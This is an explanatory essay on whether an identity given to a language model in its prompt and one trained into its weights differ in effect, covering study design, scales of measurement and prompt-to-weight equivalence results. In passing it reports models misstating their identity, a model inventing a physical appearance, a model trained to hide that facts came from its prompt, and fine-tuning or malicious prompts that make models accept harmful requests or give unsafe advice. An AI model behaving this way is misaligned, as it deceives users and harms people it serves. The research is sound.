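# Identity given in the prompt and identity trained into the weights: do they change a language model's behaviour differently?

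## Two ways to give a language model an identity

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models, and each chatbot has something like an identity: a name, a manner of speaking, and a stock of answers about what it is. Developers can produce this identity in two main ways. They can describe it in text that the model processes before it answers, which gives an in-context identity. Or they can train the model further until it shows the identity without any such text, which gives a parametric identity, named after the parameters, or weights, that training changes.

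A prompted identity and a trained one can look the same to users. A customer talking to a sarcastic shopping assistant cannot easily tell whether one line of instructions or a week of training made it sarcastic. Whether the two really produce the same behaviour matters to developers because they can try out a character with a prompt in minutes, but the trial is useful only if it predicts how a model trained to have that character would behave.

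### Weights, prompts and activations

The weights are the lasting part of a model. A neural network consists of connected units, and a weight is the strength of one connection, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 experts. In pre-training, the first stage, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model. Post-training adjusts the same weights to make the base model useful for a purpose such as answering questions. After release, the weights usually stay fixed, according to an OECD definition quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a survey of such definitions. Answering users' questions doesn't change the weights unless the developer trains the model again.

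The prompt is all the text that the model receives in use. It often begins with a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the model and is normally hidden from the user. The user's messages and the model's earlier replies follow. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a conditional probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ), which gives the chance of each possible next token (a word or part of one) after the tokens so far. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. With the weights added as θ, the expression becomes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ; θ). An in-context identity adds tokens to the w's without changing θ, while a parametric identity changes θ itself.

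Activations are the numbers that a model computes between the prompt and the next token. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, computes them. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks. In each block, a multi-layer perceptron adds associations from the weights to the vector, and attention brings in information from earlier tokens. For each token, the model computes a "key", which indexes the information at that position, and a "value", which holds that information. For a later token, the model computes a "query" and fetches the values whose keys match the query best. The software stores the keys and values in the KV cache. After the last block, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

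Beckmann and Butlin use the phrase "Michael Jordan plays" as an example. Attention carries "Michael" forward to the position of "Jordan". The perceptron layers combine the two names from the prompt and retrieve an association stored in the weights, "plays basketball". Attention then carries this association to the last position, where the model predicts "basketball". In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 attention links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier positions). One line about a persona at the top of a prompt can therefore influence every later word, for as long as the line stays in the prompt.

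### One sarcastic assistant, five routes

Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on how developers shape a model's personality, gives an example in which two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B are asked where to buy steroids. The original flatly refuses. A copy trained to be sarcastic also refuses, but first teases the user about becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, then mentions legal supplements. A developer who wanted the sarcastic assistant could have tried at least five methods.

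The easiest way to give a language model an identity is with a system prompt, such as "You are a sarcastic assistant. Mock the question, then help anyway." *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (2023) describes how minor changes to the opening of a coding assistant's prompt and to the sample exchanges in it produced confident, insecure, kindly and arrogant versions of the assistant.

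Those sample exchanges can also give the model an identity without a description, through in-context learning. If the developer puts a dozen sarcastic conversations in the prompt and leaves out the word "sarcastic", the model will still tend to reply sarcastically. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) recounts how Askell and colleagues (2021) used fourteen sample conversations to make a base model act as a helpful assistant.

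Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can use the same conversations as training data. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make sarcastic replies more probable, and the developer then discards the examples. In preference training, the model generates several candidate replies instead of imitating a given one. A person or another model picks the most sarcastic, and training makes replies like it more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Character training uses both methods. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* describes it as changing the weights to make a stable base persona.

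The fifth route is to train the model on descriptions of the assistant. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), the developer generates articles, manuals and forum posts that all treat it as a fact that the assistant is sarcastic, and trains the model on them. None of these documents has to contain a sarcastic reply. Marks and colleagues summarise a clear example from Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, with no demonstrations. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. The prompt still had to name Pangolin to bring out the trait learned in training.

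Other methods combine these two or use neither. Context distillation trains a model to answer without a prompt the way it previously answered with one. Activation steering adds a vector for the desired trait to the model's activations while it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights.

The routes differ in where the sarcasm resides afterwards, and so in who controls it.

| What carries the sarcasm | Where it sits | How long it lasts | Who can remove it |
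|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, with or without examples | Text that the product's software puts before each conversation | As long as the software keeps sending it | The developer, by deleting it |
| Instructions or examples from the user | The transcript of one conversation | Until that conversation ends | The user, by starting a new one |
| Activations, including the KV cache | Memory of the machines running the model | While the conversation is being processed | Whoever changes the text that produced them |
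| Weights, after SFT, preference training or SDF | The model file | Across all conversations, until further training | Whoever holds the file and can train it |

A user who cannot delete a system prompt can still weaken its effect. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the opening description of a character is necessarily brief and that the conversation extends or overwrites it, so a user may coax the model into a different role without meaning to. An identity trained into the weights is also hard for the developer to control if the model is open-weight, meaning that anybody can download it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall such models and that others can remove their safeguards more easily. Presumably, anyone with the means could also train away a sarcastic persona, for example, and the developer could not remove that persona from copies already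 in circulation.

### Name, character and self-description

Researchers use the word "identity" for at least three things, and much confusion in this literature comes from sliding between them.

A language model's identity can mean which model it is, including its name, version and maker. Questions about these facts have correct answers, but models often get them wrong. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) sorts the errors into six types, including giving another model's name, crediting the wrong creator and claiming another model's abilities. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, measured such errors in 16 models. They hid questions about name, maker and country of origin inside stories, pictures and unrelated tasks, and an automated interviewer followed up as many as three times when the model dodged. The share of conversations in which a model flatly claimed a wrong identity ranged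 from 0% to 82%, with MiniMax-M2.5 the highest. Successive versions of one model could differ widely, with Kimi-K2.5 at 61% and Kimi-K2.6 at 11%. These rates are for indirect questioning, not ordinary use, and Krishna and Jain expect models to do adequately on direct questions. They suspect that some models picked up a wrong name through distillation, which is training on another model's outputs, but their experiment does not test this.

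Identity can also mean a model's character: its manner, values and habits of response. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, separates character from the question of which model is responding. Loi observes that regular users of Anthropic's Claude feel able to recognise a "Claudish" reply. But a human parodist can write one, another model can imitate one, and Claude itself will write quite differently on request. The same character can therefore appear in different systems, and one system can change character. The paper is philosophical and leaves open whether users would still recognise the character in blind tests with the familiar catchphrases removed, but the distinction doesn't depend on the answer.

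The last is how the model describes its own nature in its answers: whether it is a person or a program, whether it is conscious, and what its "I" refers to. These descriptions are usually called beliefs, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to them. Some are plainly false. Marks and colleagues cite a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business and told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. Others cannot be scored because there is no agreed answer. Philosophers disagree about what a chatbot's "I" refers to, if anything: the weights, one running conversation, the hardware or the persona. Beckmann and Butlin think three candidates remain strong. According to Lambert, the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 treats consciousness and moral status as open questions.

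A system prompt can give a model an occupation without replacing its trained name. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told Qwen 3 32B in a system prompt that it was an economist and asked where it came from. It answered that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it. When they told it that it was a debugger and asked its name, it answered "Qwen". The economist prompt would count as a failure in an experiment on names, but might well count as a success in an experiment on economic advice. So a finding that training fixes a model's name more firmly than a prompt does would not show whether the same holds for sarcasm or for claims to be conscious.

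### Why a prompt never works alone

The Qwen example also shows that a prompt acts on a model that training has already shaped. In one sense this is true even of a base model. The word "sarcastic" in a system prompt has an effect only because the model learned to continue a sarcastic character's lines during pre-training on human writing.

Shanahan and colleagues built on this fact an influential description of chatbots as role-playing. A prompt sets the scene like the opening of a script, and the model continues with what such a character would plausibly say, drawing on the novels, interviews and forum threads in its training data. Unlike an actor, who settles on a part beforehand, the model keeps a range of characters in play, each consistent with the text so far, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A player asks a chatbot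 to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the chatbot generates that last reply again, it sometimes names a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, which means that it had never fixed on one. They conclude that a base model has no true voice of its own beneath the roles.

But they limit the account to base models and say that its validity after fine-tuning is unclear. Almost everyone who uses a chatbot uses a fine-tuned one. Such a model has a default persona, the character it shows when no prompt assigns one. In commercial chatbots this is usually a polite and helpful AI assistant. Marks and colleagues hold that the role-play account still largely applies after fine-tuning. In their view, pre-training supplies a large cast of possible characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant". Lu and colleagues found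 evidence of continuity between the two stages. When they pushed base models along the direction in activation space that separates the default assistant from other roles, the models more often described themselves in terms of helpful human work, such as that of therapists and consultants. Lu and colleagues also conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to its default persona, since some ordinary conversations can pull it away.

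Most personas in prompts therefore modify a character the model already has. Lu and colleagues found that models given roles close to the assistant's own, such as lawyer or researcher, typically took on the job but went on calling themselves AI. Even the authority of a system prompt comes from training. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and a model follows such a ranking because it was trained to. Since no identity comes purely from the prompt, an experiment can only compare a persona added by text with the same persona added by further training, both starting from the same trained model.

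That comparison raises a weak question and a strong one. The weak question is whether the effects differ in size or durability, for example whether trained sarcasm is sharper than prompted sarcasm, or lasts longer when a user asks the assistant to drop it. In a lecture, Lambert lists prompting, steering and training in order of increasing effect, and says that prompting gets "shockingly far" but is not stable. A difference of this sort would surprise few researchers.

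Researchers disagree more about the stronger claim, that prompting and training have different kinds of effect. Marks and colleagues lean against it. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt can all move a model along the same persona vectors, which are directions in its activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Marks and colleagues infer that training on a persona can be regarded as another way of conditioning the model, much like prompting. This inference is reasonable, but training and prompting could move a model along the same direction and still have different effects elsewhere in the network. Shanahan and colleagues raised the opposite possibility when they wrote that, after fine-tuning, the line between the simulator and the characters it simulates "may start to break down". If it does, a model trained to be a sarcastic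 assistant might be doing something other than simulating one. An experiment that finds the trained model more sarcastic than the prompted one cannot decide between these views, because a longer prompt with more examples might make the prompted model just as sarcastic.

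## How to compare the two fairly, and what would show a difference in kind

To separate the effect of the method from the effect of its strength, an experimenter has to apply both prompting and training at several strengths and compare prompted and trained models that are, for example, equally sarcastic.

### Matching the dose

The ideal experiment starts with one model and one set of material about the identity, such as a page describing a sarcastic assistant and a thousand sample exchanges. The experimenter builds a series of prompted versions from this material, using one sentence of the description, then the whole page, then the page with 8, 32 or 128 exchanges. Training the model on the same material gives a second series, with the weights saved after 50 steps, 100 steps and so on. Every version answers the same questions, and the experimenter counts the sarcastic replies. Suppose the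 prompt with 32 exchanges and the weights saved at 200 steps both produce sarcastic replies 60% of the time. The experimenter can then compare these two versions on measures that weren't used to match them, such as how many factual questions each gets right, or how soon each drops the sarcasm when a user complains.

Published studies have used parts of this design. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its prompt or as training data, then tested both versions on reversed statements and logical inferences. Both versions received the same information, except with the largest datasets, where the prompt held only an eighth of the documents. The effect could still differ, since a model may learn more from the same text by one route than by the other.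 *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead matched on an effect, comparing how strongly activation steering and prompting brought out the desired trait at the same level of coherence.

For personas, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, came closer to the full design. They trained models on short reactions to everyday events, all written as if by someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as that they are incapable. They also gave models each belief in prompts of five strengths, from a single sentence to a description with 32 of the training examples. But for each model they reported the most effective prompt, which may not be the one that matches the trained version.

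The measure used to match the doses should also leave room for scores to differ. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B played historical figures. On questions about name, birthplace and occupation, prompted models answered in character 100% of the time and fine-tuned ones 98.4%, so the doses look equal. But on open questions about their view of the world, a judge model rated the prompted versions 59 out of 100 for staying in character and the fine-tuned ones 87. The identity questions were probably too easy to separate a moderate dose from a heavy one. A measure on which both versions score about 50% would be better.

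Matching compares the routes separately. A crossed design also combines them, using four versions of the model: neither route, prompt only, training only, and both. It shows whether the effects add up, reinforce each other or interfere with each other. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a small example with Qwen3-4B and harmful requests. The original model accepted none of them. A malicious system prompt raised acceptance to 76.1%, fine-tuning without a prompt raised it to 100%, and the two together also gave 100%. Because training alone had already reached the maximum, the combined result can't show how the routes interact. Less training, leaving acceptance below 100%, would have made it possible to test this.

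### Other differences between a prompt and a training run

Even at equal doses, prompted and trained models often differ in ways that have little to do with the route.

A prompt usually tells the model what to be, while training data shows the behaviour. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared a Qwen-2.5 model told to "act paranoid" with versions fine-tuned on paranoid behaviour. The prompted model added notes that it was an AI and not really paranoid, but the fine-tuned ones didn't. Training may explain that difference, but so may the word "act", which implies a performance. To separate the two explanations, the comparison also needs a model prompted with examples and no instruction, and another trained on documents that only describe the trait.

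Unequal dose, where one method applies the identity more strongly than the other, remains a problem in any study that compares a single prompt with a single training run. The only solution is to test both methods at several doses.

The training responses often come from another model. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on in-character answers written by Claude Sonnet 4, whereas a prompted Llama writes its own. The fine-tuned model may therefore pick up some of Claude's habits along with Darwin's opinions. Context distillation avoids this because the prompted model writes the training data. Alternatively, the experimenter can put the other model's answers in the prompt as examples, so that both versions learn from the same source.

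Some studies leave the persona prompt in place when they test the trained model, as Sturgeon and colleagues did with their fine-tuned personas. Their result then belongs to the "both" version of the crossed design, but it can be mistaken for an effect of training alone. To avoid this problem, researchers can test the trained model with no system prompt and with an unrelated one. When Wu and colleagues did this, the effect of training fell to between 44% and 88% of what it was with the training prompt.

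Fine-tuning on almost anything has side effects. Wu and colleagues trained control versions on emotionally neutral replies to the same events, and these versions became 14 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose answers expressing a sense of worth. Without the controls, some of that shift would have looked like an effect of the "worthy" persona. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that training a model on documents about one false fact weakened its ability to tell real things from invented ones. A fair comparison therefore needs a version trained on the same amount of neutral material. The prompted side also needs a control, such as neutral text of the same length.

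Asking a model about its character can give a different answer from watching what it does. Using standard questionnaires about self-esteem, loneliness and similar traits, Wu and colleagues could tell negative beliefs from positive ones but not one negative belief from another. The differences were clearer on tasks, where models trained to believe they were incapable more often answered "I don't know". A fair comparison therefore includes tasks in which the persona would change a decision, and doesn't match the prompted and trained models on self-description alone.

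Many studies use a language model as the judge. Sturgeon and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade personas that a Claude model had helped to write, so any preference the judge had for Claude's prose would favour the fine-tuned side. Using a judge from another developer, and not telling it how the persona was produced, reduces this risk. Wu and colleagues avoided judges in their main tests by computing the probability the model assigned to each of several fixed replies. A judge's score is also much less informative once a model has been trained to increase it. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to use false facts from its prompt without naming the prompt as the source, and warn that this training makes their main measure harder to trust.

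### What a difference of degree means

Prompting and training differ only in degree if both change the strength of the persona, and each measure of behaviour depends only on that strength, in the same way for both methods. The amount of prompting or training needed to reach a given strength may differ greatly, and training may strengthen the persona much more than any practical prompt. But if a prompted and a trained model score the same on a measure that always rises with the persona's strength, their personas are equally strong, and the models must also score the same on every other measure.

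Psychologists test the same idea with state-trace analysis. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* (Jarvis, Keage and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the understanding of other people's thoughts and feelings. The researcher plots one measure against another, with a point for each condition or group. If a single hidden quantity drives both measures, all the points lie on one curve that only rises or only falls. If the points stray from such a curve by more than chance allows, there is more than one hidden quantity.

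Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found such a curve among trained models. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice in one domain, such as medicine, and counted unsafe answers both there and in other domains, such as do-it-yourself repairs. The two rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(*p*_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*_trained),

where Φ⁻¹, the probit function, converts a rate into a position on a bell curve measured in standard deviations. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line. Adding prompted models to this plot would be a direct test of the single scale. If prompts that produce equally unsafe medical advice also produce equally unsafe repair advice, their points will fall on the same line.

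The same study shows why comparing prompting with only one training method isn't enough. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three layers, the slope β from medicine to repairs was 0.63 for the first three and 0.37 for the last three. Once the models had learned the unsafe behaviour well, those trained in the last layers spread it less to repairs than those trained in the first layers, even when both gave unsafe medical advice at the same rate. By the definition above, these two ways of training differ in kind, so a prompted model that doesn't fit the line for one training method might still fit the line for another.

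### Results that would count against a single scale

The clearest evidence of a difference in kind would be a pattern of behaviour that one method produces and the other doesn't at any strength. Suppose the trained assistant is sarcastic in 60% of replies and never admits to playing a part, while every prompted version that is equally sarcastic sometimes admits it. Researchers could only establish this for the versions they had tried. In Wu and colleagues' behavioural tests, prompts reproduced the effects of training in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Both exceptions involved Qwen3-8B, and a better prompt might have reproduced those effects too.

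Some differences in profile are also trivial. For example, only a prompted model has a text it can point to as the source of its name. If that counted, prompting and training would differ in kind by definition. The difference isn't inevitable either, since Sutradhar and Roger got a model to present many facts from its prompt as its own knowledge.

In a double dissociation, the prompted model scores higher on one measure and the trained model scores higher on another, even though strengthening either the prompt or the training raises both scores. A difference in strength alone can't produce this pattern, because the stronger model would score higher on both measures. A simple dissociation, in which one measure changes and the other doesn't, is much weaker evidence of a difference in kind. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*,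 compare the unchanged measure to a barometer whose needle can stick, so that a steady reading doesn't prove steady pressure. A double dissociation requires only the assumption that neither measure moves systematically in the wrong direction.

Many published dissociations don't meet this standard. Jarvis and colleagues reanalysed an influential study in which people with psychopathy did worse than healthy people at inferring feelings but not thoughts. The results of all five groups were compatible with a single rising curve. Such a curve can be steep in one place and nearly flat in another, so one score can drop while the other barely moves. With only five groups, though, the test may have had little power to detect a second quantity.

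*InterviewSim* (2026) compared two ways of making Qwen3-8B imitate real people from their interviews. Fine-tuning gave a slightly better likeness of personality than 100 examples in the prompt (77.8% against 74.8%), but it also contradicted the person's actual statements more often (16.6% against 13.8%). This apparent double dissociation between style and facts may only reflect a stronger imitation, since fine-tuning used about 1,375 examples per person. Stronger imitation by either route might bring both more style and more invention. Comparing two conditions can't rule this out, because some rising or falling curve always fits two points. Only tests with several different numbers of examples would show whether more examples in the prompt also lead to more contradictions.

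Effects of opposite sign at a matched dose would be even more striking. A sarcastic prompt might make the assistant more accurate, while equally sarcastic training makes it less accurate. Neutral training can shift a measure by itself, so the trained persona should be compared with a neutrally trained model as well as with the original. A difference in sign can also be misleading when a measure first rises and then falls with dose. If a little sarcasm improves accuracy and a lot harms it, a small error in matching the doses can put the two versions on opposite sides of the peak.

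Researchers can also look for different mechanisms inside the network. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used a probe, a simple model that predicts from the activations which tasks a persona prefers. A probe fitted to the default assistant also predicted the preferences of prompted personas, with correlations typically between 0.4 and 0.7, but it hardly predicted those of a "sadist" persona trained into the weights. A new probe fitted to the trained model reached 0.71, so the trained preferences could be read from the activations, but apparently along a different direction. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only one trained persona, and the researchers kept the sadist prompt in place while reading the activations.

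A difference in mechanism between prompting and training can't show a difference in kind unless it is larger than the differences found within each. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared instructions with examples as prompts for the same simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 20 attention heads that mattered most for instructions and the 20 that mattered most for examples had only 4 in common, though both kinds of prompt can lead to the same answer. Zhao and colleagues found differences within training too. Trained behaviour that stayed tied to one system prompt depended mainly on activations at that prompt's position, while trained behaviour that spread widely depended more on activations at the marker that opens the assistant's reply.

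### When percentages look like synergy

The crossed design can also test whether the prompt affects a trained model differently from an untrained one, a difference statisticians call an interaction. It is easy to see an interaction in percentages where there may be none. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), often give a simpler picture. Suppose the log-odds of the sarcastic persona start at −4 and each route adds 3.

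| Version | Log-odds | Chance of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 1.8% |
| Prompt only | −4 + 3 = −1 | 27% |
| Training only | −4 + 3 = −1 | 27% |
| Both | −4 + 3 + 3 = 2 | 88% |

Each route multiplies the odds of the persona by *e*³, or about 20, in every row. The odds rise from 1:55 with neither route to 1:2.7 with one and 7.4:1 with both. In percentages, this constant effect looks like strong synergy. Each route alone adds about 25 points, so adding percentages predicts about 52% for the two together, but the actual figure is 88%, because the same step of 3 in log-odds is worth 25 points at the bottom of the scale and 61 in the middle. Had the persona started at log-odds of 0, or 50%, each route alone would have given 95% and both together 99.8%, and the second route would have looked almost useless.

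Repeating a statement makes people more likely to call it true. Measured in percentages, this effect is usually larger for ambiguous statements than for very plausible or implausible ones, but on the probit scale the effect can be the same size for every statement (Aktepe and Heck, 2025, *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*).

Log-odds are a natural choice for personas because, under Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale, and the belief-dynamics model of in-context learning relies on this. Other scales are possible, though, and 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds. Researchers can get around this by adding half a success and half a failure to the counts, but the result then depends on the size of the test. No sarcastic replies in 100 gives log-odds of −5.3, and none in 1,000 gives −7.6. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment,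 a safety prompt cut the trained model's acceptance of harmful requests from 100% to 26.2% and left the original model's at 0%. The original model's rate couldn't fall any further, so these figures can't show whether the prompt affected the two models differently.

An interaction that remains in log-odds might still disappear on some other scale. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that a change of scale can remove any interaction in which the lines on the graph do not cross. If the lines cross, no scale that keeps the values in order can remove the interaction. The lines would cross if the sarcastic prompt raised sarcasm from 2% to 27% in the original model but lowered it from 27% to 10% in the trained one.

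If the prompt and the training together produce less sarcasm than one of them alone, that crossing doesn't prove a difference in kind, because too much encouragement of any sort might backfire. The experimenter can check by replacing the training with a second sarcastic prompt. If two prompts together also produce less sarcasm than one, the reversal comes from the total amount of encouragement rather than from mixing the routes. If the effects simply add, that doesn't prove the routes are alike either, because two quite different mechanisms can each add 3 to the log-odds.

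## Whether a prompt can be rewritten as a change to the weights

For a single step of text generation, a prompt acts like a temporary change to the weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a weight change that makes the model produce the same output without the prompt as the original model produces with it. But the formula gives a different change for every question and for every word of the answer, whereas training makes one change that has to serve for all of them. The result therefore leaves open whether prompting and training differ in kind.

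### A patch for one block

Deleting a prompt changes the vector that attention passes to the perceptron in the same block. A change to the perceptron's weights can make up for the difference.

Suppose the prompt tells the assistant to be sarcastic, and the model is processing the last token of a customer's question. The formula uses four symbols:

- *a* is the attention output at that token without the prompt.
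- *a*_C is the attention output at the same token with the prompt.
- δ = *a*_C − *a* is what the prompt contributes.
- *W* is the perceptron's first weight matrix, which multiplies the vector that comes from attention.

With the prompt, the perceptron begins by computing *W a*_C. Without the prompt it computes *W a*. The task is to find a patch Δ*W* for which (*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *W a*_C, or more simply Δ*W a* = *W*δ. One solution is

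Δ*W* = (*W*δ) *a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²,

where *a*ᵀ is *a* written as a row and ‖*a*‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying the patch by *a* gives *a*ᵀ*a* = ‖*a*‖² on top, which cancels the denominator and leaves *W*δ, as required. The later parts of the perceptron then receive the same numbers as they would with the prompt, so they give the same output. The formula fails only when *a* is zero.

The patch has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of the row *a*ᵀ. Many other matrices would also work, but Dherin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. The running model never computes this patch, and its weights don't change. The result is only that calculating with the prompt and calculating with the patch give the same answer.

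A case with two dimensions makes the limits of the patch easy to see. Let *W* be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Let the attention output be *a* = (1, 0) without the prompt and *a*_C = (1, 1) with it. Then δ = (0, 1) and ‖*a*‖² = 1, and the matrices, written row by row, are

Δ*W* = [0 0; 1 0] and *W* + Δ*W* = [1 0; 1 1].

The patched matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), exactly as the prompt did. For another question, the attention output without the prompt might be (0, 1). The patched matrix turns (0, 1) into (0, 1), so the patch has no effect, although the actual prompt might have changed this output a great deal.

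In general, the patched matrix turns (*p*, *q*) into (*p*, *p* + *q*). The patch has its full effect on questions that resemble the original, a partial effect on those that overlap with it, and the opposite effect on a question with output (−1, 0), which becomes (−1, −1). A prompt for sarcasm would presumably make the answers to all these questions more sarcastic.

A second patch can match the prompt's effect on a second question, but the two patches together determine the results for every other question. Suppose the prompt also turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). The patch for that question is [0 1; 0 0], and with both patches the matrix becomes [1 1; 1 1], which gives the right answer to both questions. However, it also turns an output of (1, 1) into (2, 2), whatever the prompt would have done to it. Likewise, a matrix that acts on vectors of 1,000 numbers can match the prompt exactly on at most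 1,000 independent vectors, and those matches determine its results for all other vectors.

### Extending the patch to whole models

Real blocks have a skip connection, which adds the attention output directly to the block's output, bypassing the perceptron. Patching *W* cannot restore the part of the prompt's effect that takes this path. Dherin and colleagues therefore add δ to the bias, a vector the perceptron adds at its last step. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the formula to every position in the text, later blocks and a common form of layer normalisation, which rescales vectors between steps. Both groups tested their formulas only on small transformers that fit straight lines to data.

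Many current models have no such bias. For Google's Gemma, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, instead changed a vector of scale factors that the model applies to the perceptron's output. They give similar solutions for the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Falcon designs. To patch a complete model, they work upwards one block at a time. Once the patched first block gives the same output as the original does with the prompt, the second block receives the same input in both models, so they can repeat the calculation there.

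One test prompt gives Gemma 3 1B a small persona, asking for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. With 32-bit numbers, the patched model produced the same token as the prompted model at every step, without access to the prompt. With less precise 16-bit numbers, the two matched on 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable version of the patch raised this to 100%. For Falcon-7B, the patched and prompted models matched at every step at both precisions. The method also worked when the context included an image.

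These tests confirm the algebra, but the method still needs the prompt. To compute the patches, Goldwaser and colleagues first ran the model with the prompt and recorded the output of every block. They repeated this for each new token, absorbing the prompt and all the text so far into the weights. The annoyed robot's sentence therefore needed a new set of weights for every token. Goldwaser and colleagues add that an equivalent change to the weights doesn't prove that a transformer runs a learning algorithm when it processes a prompt.

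The theorem is also weak evidence about learning, because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of a network before training, whose output is gibberish. Dherin and colleagues show that the patches for successive prompt tokens can be written as gradient descent, the algorithm behind most training, but they point out that any series of additions to a matrix can be written this way. They have better evidence from the line-fitting task, where they fine-tuned a small transformer on the same examples that they put in its prompt. The patches and the fine-tuning reduced the error at a similar rate and changed the weights in similar directions. For that task, prompting does look like a brief period of training. The experiment did not test personas, which are much less uniform things to learn than a straight line.

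### One patch for every question

The theorem shows that, for any given question, some change to the weights reproduces the prompt's effect, but that change may differ from one question to the next. A trained identity is a single change used for every question, so the theorem doesn't establish whether an assistant trained to be sarcastic about shoes will be as sarcastic about tax returns as one prompted to be sarcastic.

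Part of the obstacle is how attention works. In a simplified version, linear attention, each prompt token adds a fixed matrix, made from its key and value, and the model multiplies the sum of these matrices by the query. For one layer, this sum stores the prompt's contribution for all possible queries. Ordinary attention rescales the attention weights so that they add up to 1, and the scaling depends on the query, so no fixed matrix can store the prompt's contribution for every query. Dherin and colleagues cite Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), who proved that a prompt cannot be converted exactly into weights in standard designs, even with linear attention, and who made exact conversion possible by adding bias terms to the attention layers.

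An approximate patch may still be good enough. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, ran Gemma 3 1B on a handful of examples with and without an instruction, and looked for one patch that came closest to all the individual ones. For the bias, the best choice is simply the average of the δ's. For the matrix, it is the Δ*W* that minimises the squared error

Σᵢ ‖Δ*W aᵢ* − *W*δᵢ‖²,

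where *i* runs over the tokens in the examples. They then deleted the instruction and tested the patched model on new cases.

| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Patched weights, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three digits, correct | 100% | 100% |
| Rewriting toxic sentences, still toxic | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Translating French words, similarity in meaning | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translating Spanish words, similarity in meaning | 98.4% | 95.0% |
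| Naming capitals or their countries, correct | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up one of 32 invented dictionary entries, correct | 100% | 91% |

The patch reproduced the simple operations with ten examples. It also reproduced the change of tone in the toxic sentences, 90.5% of which were toxic before rewriting, but the rewritten sentences were less faithful to the original meaning (62.2 against 68.1 on an automatic score). The patch for capitals did much worse, which may be partly because it came from only five examples.

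The dictionary test shows how narrow a patch can be. Mazzawi and colleagues built the patch using questions such as what the value for a key "is". When they asked instead what the dictionary "stored" under that key, accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7% with 32 entries and from 100% to 83.3% with four. A persona has to keep working despite far greater changes of wording. But sarcasm may be closer to the change of tone, which the patch handled well, than to a list of 32 facts. Mazzawi and colleagues didn't test a persona, and Gemma 3 1B is a very small model.

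### Training the prompt in

Context distillation trains the model until it behaves as if the prompt were there, instead of using an exact formula to change the weights. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Askell and colleagues (2021) and to *Learning by distilling context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022).

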